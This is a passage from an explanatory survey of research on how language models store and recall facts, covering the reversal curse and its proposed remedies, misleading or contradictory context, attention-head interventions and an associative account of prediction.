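The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama 7B also scored close to zero in the reverse order, and a dataset more than ten times as large made no difference.

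Accuracy can hide a small effect, so Berglund and colleagues also compared log-probabilities. For people whose names had come before their descriptions in training, they gave the model each description and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong name. They tested four model sizes, with three training runs each. In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The description therefore had no detectable effect as a cue for the name, even though the model had seen it after that name in 30 different sentences. However, each test covered only 30 facts, so it could have missed a weak effect.

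Berglund and colleagues also tested for the problem using real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked ten times for the child of each parent, and GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

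This second experiment is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. They also kept only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so some of the difference comes from how they chose the pairs. But the Llama-1 models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, even though they hadn't had the later training that might have taught GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals. The gap is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5, it was 9 percentage points on the WikiProfile facts that the model had encoded.

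Models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a statement in one order, along with three worked examples, and asked for it in the other order. Accuracy was 100% in almost every case, and the lowest was 96.7%, from a model with 350 million parameters. In this task the prompt contains the name, so attention can copy it. When the fact is only in the weights, the model has to produce the name from the description, and training on the sentence in the opposite order didn't teach the models to do that.

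### What next-token training changes

For a sentence "A is B", the training penalty includes one term for A and one for B:

penalty = −log P(A) − log P(B | A is)

When a model is trained on "A is B", the loss doesn't include the term P(A | B is). "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, so the model can make one likely without changing the other, even though Bayes' rule relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. Human writers vary the order, and a model that had learned this habit would also raise the probability of the reversed sentence. Berglund and colleagues included some facts in both orders in the training data, which should have encouraged the model to learn the habit, but this didn't help.

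The description of an MLP as a set of keys and values suggests what happens inside. Suppose training on "A is B" stores the fact in a matrix that maps a key k, which stands for A, to a value v, which stands for B. The simplest such matrix is W = vkᵀ, and

Wk = (k · k) v

Wv = (k · v) v

When the input is k, the output points towards B. When the input is v, the output is zero if k and v are at right angles, and otherwise still points towards B, never towards A. *DiffER* (2026) describes MLPs as one-way memories, in which reaching a value does not activate its key. The transposed matrix, kvᵀ, contains the same numbers and would map v back to k, but the model never multiplies by it.

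A real training step changes many weights at once, including some that affect how the model represents B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that it would be sensible for this step to add information about A to the representation of B, but that it doesn't because it depends only on how well the model just predicted B from A. Whether the model will later have to predict A from B has no effect on the step.

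Grosse and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Berglund and colleagues, found evidence of the same asymmetry with ordinary training texts. They estimated how much individual texts influence the output of models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model had to produce B from A, texts with A before B had far more influence than texts with B before A, which seemed to matter only by making B more likely in general.

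### A proof for one attention layer

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that the failure occurs in a very simple transformer. It has one attention layer and no MLP. Its input consists of an entity and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and attention gives each of them a weight of ½:

logits = ½ W × entity vector + ½ W × relation vector

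Here W is the combined value-output matrix, which determines what attention copies. Every entity has its own dimension, so the main part of W is a table with a column for each input and a row for each answer. It has four blocks:

| | Input is a wife | Input is a husband |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is a wife | wife to herself | husband to wife (reverse) |
| Answer is a husband | wife to husband (forward) | husband to himself |

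If the training data contains only facts like "Alice's husband is Bob", the input is always a wife. Many matrices would answer questions about these facts correctly. Ma and colleagues use an earlier result that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measures its overall size). They prove that in this solution the reverse block is zero. When asked for Bob's wife, the model can still use the relation to favour wives over husbands, but it gives every wife the same logit.

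A single couple is enough to show the core of the argument, if we leave out the relation. Let the forward entry be 1 and the reverse entry g, with zeros elsewhere. For a two-by-two matrix, the nuclear norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, so

norm = √(1 + g² + 2|g|) = 1 + |g|

This is smallest when g is 0. A reverse entry would make the matrix larger without improving the answer to any training question.

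The proof makes strong assumptions. The attention weights never change, each entity is a single token, and the entities' embeddings are fixed and at right angles to each other. The vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband". Training proceeds in very small steps until the loss is low, and the problem has a single best solution. In a real model, the embeddings also change during training and many facts share the same weights, so learning one direction could in principle affect the other. The proof shows why training has no tendency to create the reverse link in the simplest case, but it doesn't rule out such a tendency in larger models.

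### Statements that link each entity to itself

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose is to add what they call an identity bridge, meaning sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about who is married to whom. In the two-by-two example, however, they force the entries that link Alice to Alice and Bob to Bob to be 1 as well. Three of the four entries are now 1, and

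norm = √(3 + g² + 2|1 − g|)

This is about 2.24 at g = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at g = 1. The same bias toward a small matrix that kept the reverse entry at zero now raises that entry to 1. Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the full model then gives the correct wife the highest logit.

In a real language model the plain version of the remedy failed. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented couples, and with sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" it never learned to answer reverse questions. It did so only with a different wording, which combined three kinds of question and answer:

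- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

When then asked for Bob's wife, the model was right about 50% of the time, compared with almost never after training on the forward facts alone. A test with parents and children gave similar results. Ma and colleagues attribute this to "Alice's husband" and "Bob" now having the same name, which leads the model to apply to Bob what it has learned about the wife of Alice's husband.

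The model also learned a shortcut from these sentences: it repeated the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% as the researchers varied weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small during training. It also depended on name length, ranging from nearly 100% for one-token numbers used as names to 10% for three-token names. The experiment shows that a model can learn to answer reverse questions without seeing any reversed facts, but 50% accuracy in one small model with carefully chosen settings is far from a general solution.

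### Training a model to predict A from B

Most other remedies train the model in the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order. They keep names and other chosen phrases intact, so "Daphne Barrington" doesn't turn into "Barrington Daphne". The resulting models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained normally with the same amount of computation.

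Other researchers change the training goal. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, which is trained partly to fill in blanks. In a test with names and descriptions, GLM reached about 80% accuracy and Llama 0%. A new fine-tuning method, BICO, then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which part of such training makes the difference by comparing ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide words. In the first, a model that sees the text on both sides fills in the hidden words. They used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) for most of their tests of this method. The second keeps the causal mask but puts a copy of the sentence with some words hidden before the complete sentence. To continue "(hidden) is B" with "A is B", the model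 has to predict A after reading B. They used Gemma 3 4B for this method.

Most facts in the training data appeared in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. The researchers then asked reverse questions about facts that had appeared in only one direction. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0%. The table shows the results for the other methods, and for training in which the researchers never hid A, so that no example required the model to work out A from B.

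| Facts | Filling in blanks | Next-token training with a masked copy | Either method if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols (small models trained from scratch) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Access to the words on both sides is therefore not enough. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model must also be trained to predict the first entity. In the fill-in models even that was insufficient, and only training that sometimes hid A and sometimes hid B worked reliably. The identity bridge seems to be an exception. It trains the model to answer "Alice" only to questions that already contain "Alice", never to a question about Bob, yet the model still gave correct reverse answers half the time. The rule holds for the training methods they tested but may not apply to every method.

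#### Two directions, two entries

They also examined whether successful training produces one representation of a fact that works in both directions. For 20 facts, they recorded MLP neuron activity when the model was about to produce B from A and when it was about to produce A from B. The two patterns were far apart. In Gemma, a probe given the difference between two patterns couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. In the fill-in model, the probe mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same entity.

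The researchers take this as a sign that the model stores each direction as a separate entry. Some of the distance is expected, since the two patterns have to lead to different answers. The probe results are better evidence because no common "reverse this fact" operation was found with linear probes, but they don't rule out a more complicated one.

### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model writes text by starting with hidden tokens and filling them in over several steps, in any order. It can use the words on both sides of a gap, and it is less prone to the reversal curse than ordinary language models are. The usual explanation is that its training hides random words, so when A is hidden in "A is B", the model has to predict it from "is B".

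Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) consider this explanation incomplete in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. In training, B is to the right of the gap, but in the reverse question, "B is (hidden)", it is to the left. A complete explanation also has to account for how what the model learned from one arrangement transfers to the other.

In a one-layer model, B's contribution to the logit of A is a product:

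contribution = attention weight on B × stored strength of the link from B to A

Many models encode position in a way that affects only the attention weight, so the stored strength is the same wherever B appears. Jeon and colleagues prove that training on "(hidden) is B" increases this strength, which the model can then use to answer the reverse question. How well this works depends on whether attention still gives B enough weight when B is on the other side of the hidden token. They also prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, under assumptions they don't claim hold for practical models.

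They tested the idea on sequences of ten tokens that contained a lowercase letter and, somewhere after it, the matching capital. The model had to restore the lowercase letter when the capital came first, an order that never occurred in training. An ordinary one-layer language model got 0% right. The diffusion model's score depended on how it encoded position:

- It scored 11.5% with absolute position embeddings, which also change what attention copies.
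- It scored 43.1% with RoPE, the rotation of queries and keys that many current models use.
- It scored 99.8% with ALiBi, which just adds a number to each attention score according to distance.

The analysis predicts this order. Fine-tuning LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on facts about parents and children in one order also raised the probability of the right answer in the other order, though not to the same level.

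Jeon and colleagues describe the storage as shared, while Coda-Forno and colleagues describe separate entries, but the two findings are compatible. The storage is shared in that the diffusion model can use the same link from B to A whether B comes before or after the gap. The link from A to B is a different entry in the same matrix, and the model learns it from examples in which B is hidden.

Diffusion models only partly avoid this problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can represent a reverse link from whether a reverse question activates it. An edit that writes a new fact into the weights may work for one wording of the question and fail for the reverse, so the paper's method writes the fact in both directions.

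### A missing link or one that is hard to reach

If a model fails to produce A from B, its weights may contain no link from B to A, or they may contain one that the question doesn't activate. Multiple-choice tests seem to support the second explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities, then gave them each person's description and asked them either to produce the name or to choose it from four options. The table gives the results for four of the models. For produced names, the score is the percentage of words in the right answer that appeared in the response. Guessing among the options would score 25%.

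| Model | Name first in training: produced | Name first in training: chosen | Description first in training: produced | Description first in training: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 64.8 | 93.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.2 | 70.3 | 91.0 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.7 | 78.3 | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 22.3 |

After training on text that put the name before the description, the models could almost never produce the name from the description, but they chose it correctly about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models had learned that the name and the description belong together and had trouble only with recalling the name from the description.

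A model can choose the right name in a multiple-choice question without any link from the description to the name. It can start from each name in the options, recall the description that followed it in training, and compare that with the question. Lin and colleagues found evidence that models do this. When they asked four models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing a name, 82–97% of the facts started with a name.

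The same habit would explain the last column. Models trained with the description first fail to recall a description from a name. Llama 2 13B had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, but when given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. The models did little better than chance on these multiple-choice questions, although they could produce the right name more than 85% of the time without options.

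Multiple choice is therefore a poor test of what a model has stored, because a model can answer correctly without the reverse link and can answer wrongly even when it has the link it needs. This also weakens the case for two-way storage in WikiProfile. The reverse questions there were no harder than the direct ones in multiple-choice form, but a forward link would be enough to answer both.

Recognising a fact is also easier than producing it when direction is not a factor. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could give the answer themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them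 declined more slowly. So a model that recognises an answer it can't produce may have a weak link in the ordinary direction rather than a hidden link in the reverse one.

For facts that a model has seen in only one order, a missing link fits the evidence better than one that is hard to reach. A hard-to-reach link should still make the right name a little more likely than a random one, and Berglund and colleagues found no sign of this. Accuracy was also exactly 0% when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid A, as we would expect if no link exists.

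By contrast, many facts in ordinary training data occur in both orders. GPT-5 answered most of the reverse questions about the facts it had encoded, so for those facts it must have some way of getting from B to A. For the rest, the link may be weak or missing, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Calderon and colleagues found that models that reason in writing before they answer recover many of these facts. This doesn't show whether the link was weak or missing, because the reasoning may make a weak link easier to reach, or it may suggest candidate names that the model then checks in the forward direction.

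A clearer test would need pretrained models and facts that appear in only one order in their training data. Berglund and colleagues suggest looking for such facts in the datasets used to train GPT-J and Bloom, where other researchers have located every mention of many entities. If the description made the right name even slightly more probable for those facts, ordinary training would have created a reverse link that the fine-tuning experiments missed.

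## What happens when the context misleads or contradicts stored knowledge

A prompt can lead a model away from an answer it has stored. Irrelevant words can do this, as when a sentence about Tokyo makes a model more likely to give Tokyo as the capital of China. A false statement about the subject of the question, such as "iPhone was developed by Google", can do it too. Irrelevant words should not change the answer, but the right response to a false statement depends on whether the text is a mistake, a story or an update.

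### Misprimes

Kassner and Schütze (2019) ran an early test in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They took sentences with a gap that BERT-large filled in correctly, such as "Birds can ___" ("fly"), and put a single wrong word and a question mark in front. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", the model predicted "talk". They call the added word a misprime, after priming experiments in psychology, in which one stimulus influences the response to the next.

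The study tested four kinds of misprime. BERT had answered every question correctly without a misprime, so the percentages are the share of answers that became wrong when one was added.

| Text in front of the sentence | Example before "Munich is located in" | Largest set (7,034 facts) | Places of birth (386 facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1% | 11.7% |
| The answer to another question of the same kind | Somalia? | 48.3% | 44.7% |
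| A wrong answer that BERT already ranked high | Prussia? | 59.9% | 99.5% |
| The same, followed by 20 short neutral sentences | Prussia? | 41.2% | 98.4% |

The most harmful misprimes were words that already competed with the right answer. For the birthplace of a man named Anatoly Alexine, BERT gave "Moscow" a probability of about 30% and "Kiev" about 20%. Adding "Kiev?" before the prompt raised "Kiev" to almost 100% and lowered "Moscow" to about 0.2%. On the logarithmic measure used earlier, the misprime's effect was 1.6 on "Kiev" and −4.9 on "Moscow".

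A lone word with a question mark is an odd way to start a sentence, and the researchers admit that their misprimes are less natural than ones written by hand. They also give a more natural example, a sentence about "Tancred, regent of Antioch" and the city he helped conquer, in which BERT filled in "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem". BERT-large is small by present standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

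### Semantic leakage

Irrelevant words in a prompt can also make related words more likely in the output. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. When they gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", it answered "school bus driver". For a man who likes koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. The literal meaning of an idiom can also leak. When the prompt described a woman who "got cold feet" before speaking, GPT-4 completed a later sentence about an injury with "ankle".

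To measure leakage, the researchers wrote 109 prompts, each with a control version that leaves out the irrelevant concept. For the first example, the control is just "He works as a". They checked which of the model's two answers was closer in meaning to "yellow". The leak rate is the percentage of cases in which the answer to the full prompt was closer, counting ties as half. A model without leakage should score 50%.

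All 13 GPT and Llama models they tested scored well above that. GPT-4o scored 70%, 77% or 85%, depending on which of three automatic methods measured the similarity. Human judges, who could also answer "neither", gave Llama 3 70B Instruct 66.7%, somewhat below the 71–77% from the automatic methods. Human judges gave GPT-4o 71–78% in Chinese, in Hebrew and in prompts that mixed either language with English.

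Llama models generally leaked more after instruction tuning, the training that turns a model into an assistant. On one of the three methods, the rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 69.6% to 78.1%. Gonen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning favours answers with more specific content. "School bus driver" is more specific than "teacher", and the colour is the only specific detail in the prompt.

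The leak rate counts only the direction of a difference, and the researchers chose concepts with strong associations, so it doesn't show how often leakage occurs in ordinary use. It also compares the model's output with its output on a shorter prompt, while leakage is defined as a stronger link than in natural text. Human writers rarely mention that someone likes yellow for no reason, so a job associated with yellow may be somewhat more likely in real text too. Even without a baseline from natural text, "cold feet" clearly shouldn't lead to an ankle injury, but for many of the other prompts, part of the effect may be a reasonable prediction.

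Leakage resembles the behaviour of subject heads, which make "basketball" more likely after Michael Jordan's name even when the question is about his country. Gonen and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, so they provide no evidence about which components cause leakage.

### Contextual entrainment

The simplest distraction is a repeated word. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that a model is more likely to produce a token that has already appeared anywhere in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, for example, they put a related fact ("On the inside, bananas are white"), an unrelated fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa") or a single random word ("Promotion").

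In every model, the added text made "white", "Ottawa" and "Promotion" more probable as answers. Without it, such tokens typically had a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%. The added text could make them 10 to 100 times as likely, an increase of 2.3 to 4.6 on the logarithmic measure, but most still had a probability of 10% or less.

An induction head copies "Sally" only after "Aunt" has occurred again, but entrainment needs no repeated trigger and occurs even with random words. This general tendency makes sense for a model trained to predict text, because a word that has appeared once in a document is more likely than usual to appear again.

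The meaning of the added sentence still matters, since false sentences distracted the models more than true ones. When the question was where Greece is, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia". Some added sentences also helped. Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's primary language came first, it gave "Spanish", because that sentence made clear that the prompt called for the name of a language.

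### Switching off the heads responsible

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads behind the effect among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each head a switch that sets its output to zero, and trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the right and the distracting answer while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capitals, this procedure selected 36 heads. The table shows averages for prompts that the procedure had not used.

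| | All heads on, no added fact | All heads on, added fact | 36 heads off, no added fact | 36 heads off, added fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right capital | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting capital | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Rank of the distracting capital | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

With all heads on, the added fact raised the distracting capital from about 1,757th place to 38th. With the 36 heads off, the added fact made much less difference. But the right capital ranked first in all four conditions. Even with the distraction, its average logit lead of 7.69 corresponds to odds of about 2,200 to 1. For well-known facts like these, entrainment is easy to measure but rarely changes the answer.

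Single prompts can come much closer to an error. When a question about Nigeria's capital followed "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", the right answer was only 2.00 ahead of "Moscow" and 0.86 ahead of "Berlin". The prompt doesn't contain "Berlin", so the model must have recalled it from the mention of Germany rather than copied it. Switching off the selected heads widened both gaps to more than 7.5, which suggests that these heads do more than copy words.

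One reason may be that the search favors any widening of the gap, whatever causes it. With the heads turned off, the gap was larger (13.20) than it had been without any distraction (10.76).

#### Shared or separate heads

For other relations, the same procedure selected between 30 and 110 heads, and the sets differed. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to particular relations. If so, reducing distraction would require a separate set of heads for each relation.

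Two later papers found more overlap. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the average log-probability per token of a whole sentence instead of a single word. "Paris is part of France" became more probable as a reply to "Which country is Tokyo in?" after it appeared in the prompt. The effect occurred across 26 open models and was weaker in larger ones. They also searched for heads separately for each of 16 relations and kept those selected in at least eight searches. Switching off these shared heads, 2–4% of the total, reduced entrainment without hurting the models' performance.

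Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested the overlap directly with 19 relations in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts put a true fact before a question of the same form, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept the cases in which the added fact reduced the right answer's lead by at least 0.5, about three-quarters of the test prompts, and measured how much of the loss each set of heads restored:

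recovery = (lead with heads off − lead with heads on) / lead lost to the added fact

A value of 1 means that switching off the heads exactly cancels the loss. Switching off the 80 heads found by searching over all relations together gave an average of 1.46, slightly more than the 1.40 for 80 heads found by searching on the tested relation alone. Heads that the single-relation searches rarely selected gave only 0.08. The general set shared an average of about 33 heads with the single-relation sets, whereas two random sets of 80 would share about 6.

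A set of heads still worked best on the relation used to find it, less well on related ones and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a mix of general and more specialised heads. They obtained similar results with Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The general set also did less damage to ordinary recall. A search on one relation can pick heads the model needs to answer questions about that relation, while a search over many relations favours heads that reduce distraction across them all. But a recovery of 1.46 is well above 1, so even the general set does more than remove the effect of the added fact.

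### Copying against recall

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested misleading sentences about the subject of the question, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying from the prompt leads to "Google", and recall from the weights leads to "Apple". The researchers built 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact, using only facts the model completed correctly without the false sentence.

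GPT-2 small preferred the false answer in 96% of cases. Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%. The researchers applied the logit lens at every position and layer of GPT-2 small to follow the two answers:

1. In the early layers, "Apple" has its highest logits at "iPhone". The first MLP raises its logit there from 0.90 to 1.93 in the second sentence. "Google" is most readable at the position where the word itself occurs.
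2. In later layers, attention carries information about both to the final "by", and both logits rise from below 1 to around 15.
3. From about the fifth of the 12 layers on, "Google" has the higher logit, and its lead grows towards the end. Attention contributes more to this lead than the MLPs do.

The false sentence therefore doesn't erase the stored fact or prevent its recall. "Apple" also gains a high logit, and the prediction depends on the summed contributions, as it does when a model combines a subject with a relation.

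A few heads contribute most of the difference. Several in layers 7 to 10 copy "Google", while one head in layer 10 and another in layer 11 account for about 70% of the total effect against it. These two also attend mostly to "Google", rather than retrieving "Apple" from "iPhone", and each lowers the logit of "Google" by about 1. Ortu and colleagues note that McDougall and colleagues (2023) had already found that the same two heads suppress copying. When "Apple" has the higher logit, this suppression contributes more than any extra support for "Apple".

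Interventions on the two heads support this account. Switching them off lowered the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention weight on "Google" by 5 raised it to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from about 30% to 50%. The researchers chose the factor 5 because it worked best of the four they tried. They applied it after the softmax step, so the weights no longer add up to 1 and a single weight can exceed 1. The result shows that the heads can change the outcome, but in a state that the model would never reach by itself.

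It may not carry over to newer models either. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that the heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B.

#### Reversing one head

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) had tried to push a model in the opposite direction, towards the prompt, a few months before Ortu and colleagues. Each prompt gave the wrong capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. Pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others gave almost 63,000 prompts. Pythia-1.4B answered with the city from the prompt in 26% of cases, with the true capital in 43%, and with neither in the rest.

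Using direct logit attribution on 200 of these prompts, they looked for heads that consistently favoured one answer. They found a "memory head" in layer 15 that favours the true capital, and multiplied its value vectors by −0.7. On the full set of prompts, the model then gave the city from the prompt in 86.2% of cases and the true capital in 4%. (The paper's abstract puts the first figure at 88%.)

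Multiplying the head's contribution by −0.7 reverses it, whereas a factor of 0 would remove it. The head therefore lowers the logit of "Warsaw" instead of raising it. The experiment shows that reversing one head's contribution can change whether the model answers from memory or context, but not that the head normally decides between them.

Pushing the model towards its stored answers was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of answers that named the true capital from 43% to only about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, since MLPs also store much of the model's knowledge.

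The researchers also analysed the matrix that determines what the memory head copies, and found that the head mainly promotes geographical words. On CounterFact, which covers many other topics, the same intervention reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. The head therefore seems to help the model recall places specifically, and the model may have no single component that controls how much it relies on its memory.

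### What tips the balance

The rule for combining cues suggests why some stored facts withstand a false sentence better than others. Suppose that the odds for "Apple" against "Google" are 1,000:1 before the false sentence, and that the sentence favours "Google" by a factor of 100. The odds are then still 10:1 for "Apple". For an obscure product with starting odds of 2:1, the same sentence would produce odds of 50:1 for the false answer. (All these numbers are invented.)

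Yu and colleagues gave Pythia-1.4B prompts that named the wrong city as a country's capital. They counted how often each country and city occurs in the Pile, the 210 million documents used to train the Pythia models, and divided the prompts into ten groups by frequency. The model gave the true capital more often when the country was more common in the Pile. It repeated the false capital less often when that city was more common, so it repeated Palikir more often than Beijing. This may be because a famous city has strong links to its own country, but the researchers didn't test that.

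Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on stored knowledge. This change appeared first for the countries mentioned most often and then extended to rarer ones. Reversing the memory head removed the effect of frequency.

How similar the true and false answers are in meaning also affects which one a model favors. Ortu and colleagues sorted their prompts by this similarity and found that models favored the true answer more often when the two were similar. In the most similar group, Pythia-6.9B favored it almost 45% of the time.

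#### Persuasion and susceptibility

To capture changes that a count of top answers misses, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two measures based on all possible answers. The persuasion score of a context is

persuasion = Σ P(answer | context, question) × log [P(answer | context, question) / P(answer | question)]

where Σ means the sum over all answers. The logarithm is the effect of the context on one answer, just as for a single cue. The score averages these effects, giving more weight to the answers that are likely once the context is there. If a false sentence moves "Apple" from 90% to 20% and "Google" from 10% to 80%, the score is 1.36. If a true sentence moves "Apple" from 90% to 99%, it is 0.07. A context that changes nothing scores 0.

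An entity's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many contexts, for a fixed question about that entity. A high score means the model's answer depends heavily on what comes before the question.

Du and colleagues computed both scores for six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 122 relations, each with 50 real entities, 50 invented ones and 600 contexts. For open questions, contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were significantly more persuasive than those that did not in 95–100% of the relations, depending on the model.

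Familiarity had a less consistent effect. In Pythia-6.9B, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions, and for 61 with yes-no questions. The smallest model showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had stored too little about the real entities. The correlation between susceptibility and how often an entity and its answer occurred close together in the Pile was only −0.23. The highest susceptibility scores fell as frequency rose, but rare pairs had both high and low scores.

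These results are also only indirect evidence about contradictions. Each entity was mentioned in only 6 of the 600 contexts, so the susceptibility scores largely reflect how far statements about other entities shift the answer. The scores also don't indicate the direction of a shift. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) later proposed the targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context moves the model's answers towards a chosen target, such as the answer the context states.

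#### Wording

Du and colleagues also varied how forcefully the context made its claim. An assertive context might read "Definitely, the capital of Slovenia is Oz." For yes-no questions, assertive contexts were usually more persuasive than plain ones, most of all in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. For open questions, assertiveness made a significant difference for only a few relations. The researchers suspect that "definitely" may simply make "Yes" more likely, which would be closer to semantic leakage than to persuasion.

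Negative statements, such as "The capital of Slovenia is not Oz", significantly changed the persuasion scores of Pythia-6.9B for most relations, raising some and lowering others. Kassner and Schütze had found that BERT-large often gave the same answer with or without a negation. It completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and in their largest set of facts, inserting "not" left its top answer unchanged for 45% of the questions.

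Explicit instructions, such as the word "Redefine" in the iPhone prompt, should matter too. GPT-2 small adopted the false statement far more often after this word than Pythia-1.4B did without it, but the models, facts and question formats also differed. Ortu and colleagues leave the effect of the prompt's structure to future work.

### When the model should follow the context

In many of these experiments, the researchers could have marked either answer as correct. The prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google" introduces a new definition, so "Google" is a sensible continuation. Ortu and colleagues take this view when they call a model confused for answering "Apple", but they also present an intervention as improving factual recall because it makes the model answer "Apple" more often.

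Updated facts are the clearest reason to follow the context. If a country has moved its capital since the model was trained, a recent news article in the prompt should override the stored answer. Fiction and hypothetical questions also require the model to set stored facts aside. Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a prompt that asks the model to pretend that Austria's official language is Tagalog. In other cases, the model should rely on its stored knowledge, because a document may contain an error or text planted to manipulate the model, known as prompt injection. Yu and colleagues mention both kinds of case and point out that an operator could turn their intervention on or off for each prompt.

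If a story says that Google developed the iPhone, the rest of the story will probably stay consistent with that, so next-token training rewards the model for repeating "Google". In a list of common errors, the same claim is likely to be followed by a correction. The model has to use other cues in the prompt to tell such texts apart, and an isolated sentence like the ones in these experiments provides hardly any.

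This also limits what we can conclude from switching off the heads behind entrainment. A head that makes "Tokyo" more likely after an irrelevant sentence may also help the model take a new fact from a relevant document. Niu and colleagues found that switching off the 36 heads lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on tasks where the model continues a pattern from worked examples, such as translation and spelling correction. But those tasks don't require the model to replace a stored fact with a new one. Zheng and Shi scored recovery only on prompts where the added fact did harm, and left tests with retrieved documents to future work. A direct test would give the model a document with an updated fact and check whether it still adopts the new answer when the heads are off.

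## What simple association explains and where it fails

Many of the results so far look like word association. A misprime makes a competing word more likely, a colour in the prompt affects which job title the model predicts, and attention heads add separate contributions from the subject and the relation. According to the associative account, cues raise an answer's probability only because they occurred with it in training.

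As a formula, the account is

score(token) = b(token) + s(cue 1, token) + s(cue 2, token) + …

Here b depends on how common the token is, and s on how strongly the cue and the token were associated in the training texts. The predicted token is the one with the highest total. If b is the logarithm of the token's frequency and s is the PMI of the pair, this is the odds rule from the "Okonkwo" example, with all cues treated as independent. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Italy" has the highest total because it often occurs with both "Colosseum" and "country".

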